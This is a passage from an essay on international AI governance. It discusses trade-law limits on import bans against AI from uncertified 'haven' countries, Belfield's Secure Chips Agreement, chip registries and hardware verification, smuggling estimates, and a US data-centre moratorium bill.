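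Trager and colleagues think protecting people from the risks of AI clearly satisfies the first and could justify a severe restriction under the third. Whether the ban satisfies the second and fourth depends on its design, but they expect it to pass if it is effective.

That condition is hard to meet. The more easily users can download a haven's models for free, the less the ban contributes to safety. An alternative is to inspect individual developers. A careful company in an uncertified country could object to losing a market because of its government. Member countries could reply that testing finished models is not enough. But if the company invited inspectors to watch its training, member countries would have to explain why its government still needed a certificate.

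Trade lawyers have not settled whether WTO rules allow a country to refuse AI products in this way. Chander argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that the rules apply to AI even though it is new, because the WTO's agreement on services covers measures that affect trade in services, whatever technology delivers them. When China argued that its commitments did not extend to the electronic distribution of recordings, the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that they did. At least 77 countries have made commitments on data processing services, so a government that shuts out foreign AI services would have to justify doing so.

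Chander also discusses a long-running controversy over whether a country may judge imported goods by how they were made or only by the goods themselves. For example, a ban on selling undersized fish concerns the product, while a ban on landing fish caught with driftnets concerns the method. The import condition goes further, because it depends on how the producer's government regulates. Trager and colleagues say only that the exceptions can "arguably" apply to production methods. Chander accepts that governments may insist on AI that meets local needs and laws, but warns that they must justify any heavier scrutiny of foreign firms.

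Sekine, in *EU's AI Regulation and International Economic Law*, is more doubtful that the WTO can settle such questions. He argues that WTO rules suit AI poorly, which makes even the EU's AI Act hard to assess under them, and that smaller trade agreements are a better place to work out common rules. Members could reduce disputes among themselves by writing the import condition into such an agreement, but a haven outside it would keep its WTO rights.

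The stronger version might be easier to defend in one respect, because a ban that applies automatically to every uncertified country looks less arbitrary than one that lets governments exempt their allies.

### Which countries would join?

By December 2026 no major power had agreed to anything like the import condition. The closest thing to a founding group was the six countries, including France and Canada, that signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November along with ten companies. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) reports that signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not.

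The United States and China have been talking to each other instead. In September 2026 the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, AI should stay "always under human control" (Catherine Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, December 2026). Neither government offered to let an outside body judge its regulators.

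Britain plans to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a broader agreement, a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, November 2026). The independent checks could eventually develop into something like certification. But the prime minister, Andy Burnham, has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). Britain would therefore be promoting the compact before it had a dedicated AI law that could be certified.

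The EU's AI Act already sets conditions for access to the EU market by putting duties on those who develop, import or distribute high-risk systems there, wherever the systems come from. Access depends on whether the product and its provider comply, not on how well the provider's home country regulates AI. Sekine adds that the EU has not promoted AI governance in its trade agreements, so it has not used them to spread a requirement that countries regulate AI well.

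On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). Only governments can adopt such a framework.

A smaller group of countries could still begin refusing these products. In the invented example, countries that supply a fifth of a developer's profit can deter it from moving if they catch half of all violations. The EU, Britain, Canada and a few others might reach that share for a developer in a small haven. They would have far more trouble refusing American AI if the United States stayed out, because their own companies depend on it. Exempting the United States would keep the group together, but it would leave out the largest producer and make the ban look arbitrary under trade law.

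A different objection from poorer countries is that they would be bound by rules they did not write. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that some countries lack a meaningful say in AI governance today, and that less advanced states will be wary of being excluded. They propose that a core group of experts and governments manage the negotiations with input from all UN members, and that countries without frontier developers have seats on the new organisation's board. The organisation's monitoring service would keep poorer countries' costs down, and these countries would receive help getting access to safe AI.

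This reply deals better with cost than with power. Giving input does not give a country a vote, and if a small group starts first, latecomers will face standards that are already written. Trager and colleagues even say the possibility of a small start puts pressure on the wider negotiations. Access to foreign markets is also worth little to a country that exports no AI, while the stronger version would require it to refuse free models from uncertified countries. If China were uncertified, a poor country might have to give up the best open-weight models available in exchange for the right to export products it does not make.

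## Withholding chips from uncertified countries, and monitoring compute

An import ban works only if customers in many countries obey it. An export ban on chips needs the cooperation of far fewer governments, because only a handful of countries make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them. It also acts earlier, by keeping developers from training models they could then sell or give away.

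Trager and colleagues treat this chip condition as a way to reinforce the import ban, though the certifier could also make it a requirement for certification. They leave chip tracking optional but recommend exploring an ownership registry in which every AI chip has a unique ID. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, has developed the idea in more detail.

### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

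In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes two new institutions that would support each other. An International AI Agency (IAIA) would set safety standards for frontier AI, monitor compliance and help spread the technology's benefits. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country unless the agency had certified that country's frontier AI regulation. A country that later complied could start buying again.

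The model for withholding chips is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which governments concluded about a decade after founding the IAEA in 1957. Article III forbids members to export nuclear material or processing equipment to states that don't comply with the IAEA's safeguards, so a country that wants foreign nuclear fuel has to accept inspection. Governments didn't settle on the IAEA's standard inspection agreement until the early 1970s, and Belfield expects a similar system for AI to take years or decades too.

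The IAIO would mostly examine regulators, while the IAIA would monitor firms and data centres and might inspect them itself. Belfield describes this difference as a matter of degree. The result is much the same for a would-be haven, which would lose its supply of chips if its oversight did not meet the standard.

AI chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, because fewer companies make them. Belfield reports that each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of all chips, so it would not affect ordinary electronics. Stockpiling is also less useful because AI companies have to keep buying new generations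 of chips to stay competitive.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Scher points out in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a discussion of a proposed treaty, that the market for AI is much larger, so refusing to sell costs more.

### Would the suppliers refuse to sell?

Belfield argues that the agreement is in the suppliers' own interest. A country that regulates its own developers would not want a compute haven to undercut its industry or be used to train dangerous systems, so Belfield sees little reason for it to sell the haven the chips to do so.

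This argument is persuasive only if the supplier has strict rules. Otherwise, the haven has nothing to undercut, and refusing to sell just loses the supplier money. The United States is the most important supplier because American companies design the leading chips. When Belfield wrote, an American executive order required companies to report their largest training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

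The suppliers cooperate on today's export controls because they are allied with the United States and share a concern about China. Those motives would not necessarily lead them to restrict sales to a friendly country with weak AI laws and money to spend.

### How many chips would a haven need?

At 40% of peak speed, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, a thousand H100s reach the 2023 proposal's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month. Belfield uses 10²⁶ FLOP, which the same cluster would need about eight years to reach:

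10²⁶ ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or 7.9 years.

| Size of training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 7.9 years | 9.5 months | 29 days |

Exporters would have to notice a thousand missing chips to stop a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. They would have to notice ten thousand or more to stop a run that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a commercially useful time, which is much easier. The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech reportedly used in Indonesia fall between those two numbers. If each did twice the work of an H100, together they would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under two years.

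The choice of compute threshold largely determines whether the chip condition can work. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposed treaties and found thresholds as low as 10²¹ FLOP. A single H100 could reach that in a month, and no export ban will keep every chip out of a country.

Belfield expects the largest training runs to become harder to hide as they grow. He thinks a run of 10²⁹ FLOP is possible by 2030. It would take tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power, more than a small country could build unnoticed.

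### Tracking the chips

Belfield would begin with a registry that tracks each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. A chain of custody would then record who is responsible for each chip, and the last recorded holder would be accountable if it disappeared.

Auditors could check a random sample of chips instead of every one. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly passed on 1% of them, an auditor who asks to see 300 at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. The test works only if the register is accurate and the auditor is free to enter the building.

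Knowing where chips are does not show what they are used for, so Belfield proposes that data centres report how customers use them, and that auditors eventually check these reports on site. Later chips could have built-in controls that confirm their location, prevent them from joining large clusters, or disable them unless an outside authority keeps renewing a digital permit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates how close 20 such mechanisms are to use. Some have more than one rating because a simple version exists but a secure one does not.

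| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud providers' billing and usage records; power monitoring; on-site inspection; export controls; reporting of large training runs |
| Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Chip registry; identity checks on cloud customers; software that confirms a chip's location |
| Needs research and development | Secure on-chip counters of computation; cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model; remote off-switches |
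| Speculative | Chips that start a large run only when several parties approve; limits on networking built into chips |

To check a chip's location, a trusted server sends it a challenge and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within two milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 300 kilometres from the server. An operator can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years.

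Software can also recognise AI training from a data centre's power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, but the users were not trying to disguise their work. Nobody has systematically tested the method on users who are.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty would need most are the least developed. Secure on-chip counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The EU, the United States and Britain have relied on developers' own figures for training compute, and none has an independent technical way to check them.

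This is a bigger problem for an agreement between rivals than for withholding chips from uncertified countries. Exporters who want to keep chips out of a haven mainly need to know where chips go and who rents them, and they could learn most of that from a registry, location checks and inspections. The advanced tools matter when a country is allowed to have the chips and others want proof that it stays within agreed limits.

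### Who would do the monitoring?

Several recent proposals call for international monitoring of compute, though most aim mainly to slow or stop dangerous training and only secondarily to prevent havens. Scholefield and colleagues want a treaty under which a network of government AI safety institutes would oversee audits of large training runs and could pause the runs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes further, proposing a "pause button" that combines chip tracking, export controls, production quotas, and hardware that halts at a set amount of computation. Both proposals would restrict dangerous training everywhere, whereas the certification plans would allow it under supervision in approved countries.

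Martin and Kelly (2026) also argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can constrain frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) suggests starting with companies, which would regularly report how much compute they use for AI research, safety research and serving customers. Outside auditors would check the figures. This could begin in one country without a treaty, and it would give a future certifier audited figures to examine.

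It is hard to check all this without exposing secrets. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, includes protecting security and proprietary information in the task of verification. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, doubts that better technology will solve the problem. One data centre may serve commercial customers, laboratories and intelligence agencies, and even summary data on its use could show a rival how quickly a country can mobilise computing power. A government that fears this will release less data. Its rivals will then be less sure that it is complying and will ask for more access, which will add to its fear.

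Daley also argues that politicians, not engineers, decide how much checking is enough. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, and the United States wanted seven. Neither number was based on seismology, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which were the kind that needed inspections.

These objections apply mostly to the United States and China. A small host country has fewer secrets in its data centres and strongly wants to keep its supply of chips, so it would probably accept inspectors more readily. But it may object to rules that the great powers won't accept for themselves. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider a third option, an international monopoly on advanced AI, which would need less invasive monitoring but could require countries to give up some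 sovereignty. They conclude that it is too soon to tell which approach is most feasible.

### What American chip controls have shown

The United States briefly had a rule that set access to advanced chips by country. The Biden administration's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, issued in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen allies and partners could buy the chips almost freely, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The tiers reflected alliances and the risk of smuggling, so a country could not move up by passing an AI safety law.

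The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, objecting that it burdened companies and relegated dozens of countries to second-tier status. Most of the requirements were due to apply two days later, so the tiers had no chance to change any country's behaviour. The withdrawal shows how easily a change of government in the main supplier country can end such a scheme.

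The November 2026 licence requirement for data centres that serve Chinese companies is better evidence. Malaysia's quick compliance suggests that a host country will give up some business to keep its chips. But Malaysia was accepting a limit on its customers, and it might be less willing to rewrite its AI laws.

Remote access would remain a problem for a wider scheme, because a developer in a haven could rent computing power in a certified country without importing any chips. The IAIO's licences would require data centres in certified countries to turn away unlicensed firms. But a customer can split its work among several providers, and each may see too little to be suspicious, so providers would have to share information to detect it.

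Smuggling has also turned out to be worse than Belfield assumed in 2024, when most assessments considered it small. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the trade is hidden. Even 10,000 H100s in a single cluster could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in under ten months. Smuggled chips usually end up with many buyers, which makes such a cluster harder to assemble, but a haven's government could help collect them.

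### An American bill with a chip condition

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a bill Senator Bernie Sanders introduced in March, is the closest thing to a chip condition in recent American legislation. It would halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes certain laws. Section 4 would also prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws.

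The bill would bar chip exports to countries without similar safeguards, and its standard goes far beyond safety. A country's laws would have to provide for government approval of AI products before release, prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth, protect electricity customers and the climate, give communities a veto over data centres, end subsidies for them and secure union jobs. Probably no country has all of these. The export ban would begin on the day of enactment, when the United States might not have them either. The bill does not create an international certifier or explain how to judge whether another country's laws are comparable.

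In practice it would start as a ban on nearly all such exports, so other countries would have a reason to change their laws only if they believed they could qualify. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez put forward a House bill of the same name, and that Republican Senator Josh Hawley called for a moratorium in November. Much of the public anger behind these efforts is about electricity bills, pollution and noise.

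Other members of Congress have wanted to restrict chip exports for a different reason. A Senate text in the Congressional Record (2025) would have made it US policy to deny export licences for the most powerful AI chips, and to restrict exports of weaker ones to countries of concern while American buyers were waiting for them. This would also have kept chips from a regulatory haven, but it would not have given the haven a way to regain access.

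### Could a haven manage without these chips?

Belfield acknowledges that the scheme depends on frontier AI continuing to need huge concentrations of computing power. Better algorithms weaken it, because if developers learn to train an equally capable model with a tenth of the operations, the cluster of 1,000 H100s that needed eight years will need less than ten months. Ansari reports that adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the computing power of the original training. A haven with few chips could therefore do a lot with an open-weight model from elsewhere.

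Developers may also learn to train across many small sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small by frontier standards, and it is unclear whether the method can scale to the largest ones.

Belfield answers that a country without new chips can't compete at the frontier. This is probably right, and it matters for the race to the bottom, because a haven that is always behind will attract few leading developers. It is less reassuring about safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous when better models exist, even if a haven develops it two years late. The chip condition can give people time to prepare defences, but it can't permanently stop a haven from reaching a given level of capability.

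A haven might instead buy its chips from China. Belfield thought that a fully Chinese supply chain was years if not decades away. Ansari finds that more recent assessments disagree, with one describing Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas and another reporting domestic chips close to recent Western designs. Chinese developers have gone to South-East Asia for Nvidia chips and expect long delays without them, which suggests that they still cannot get enough good chips at home. If so, China would have few to spare for a haven. But a strict chip condition would give Chinese chipmakers more customers and more reason to expand, and Ansari cites a game-theoretic model in which controls that are too severe speed up a rival's own industry.

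### Two classes of country

Critics of the NPT say that it allows some states to have a dangerous technology and denies it to others. Belfield expects similar complaints about chips, for example from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, which import many of them and had no effective frontier AI regulation at the time. The Secure Chips Agreement is fairer than the NPT in one way, since any country could in principle qualify for the chips by regulating well. Belfield also proposes that the IAIA share access to AI, as the IAEA promotes peaceful nuclear energy.

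Off-switches built into chips would make the resentment worse. A country might accept inspectors and still refuse to run its hospitals and banks on chips that a foreign government could disable. Ansari rates remote disablement as politically speculative for this reason. Sharing control of the switch among several governments might help, but nobody has worked out a detailed design.

Belfield's reply about China is less convincing. China might see the agreement as another hostile act, but Belfield argues that it would improve on the existing controls because China could regain access by proving compliance. Yet Belfield also thinks the IAIA would more likely consist of US allies without China, partly because of fears of espionage. If China can't join the body that certifies countries, it has no obvious way to regain access, and it has a strong reason to make its own chips and sell them to other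 countries the agreement shuts out.
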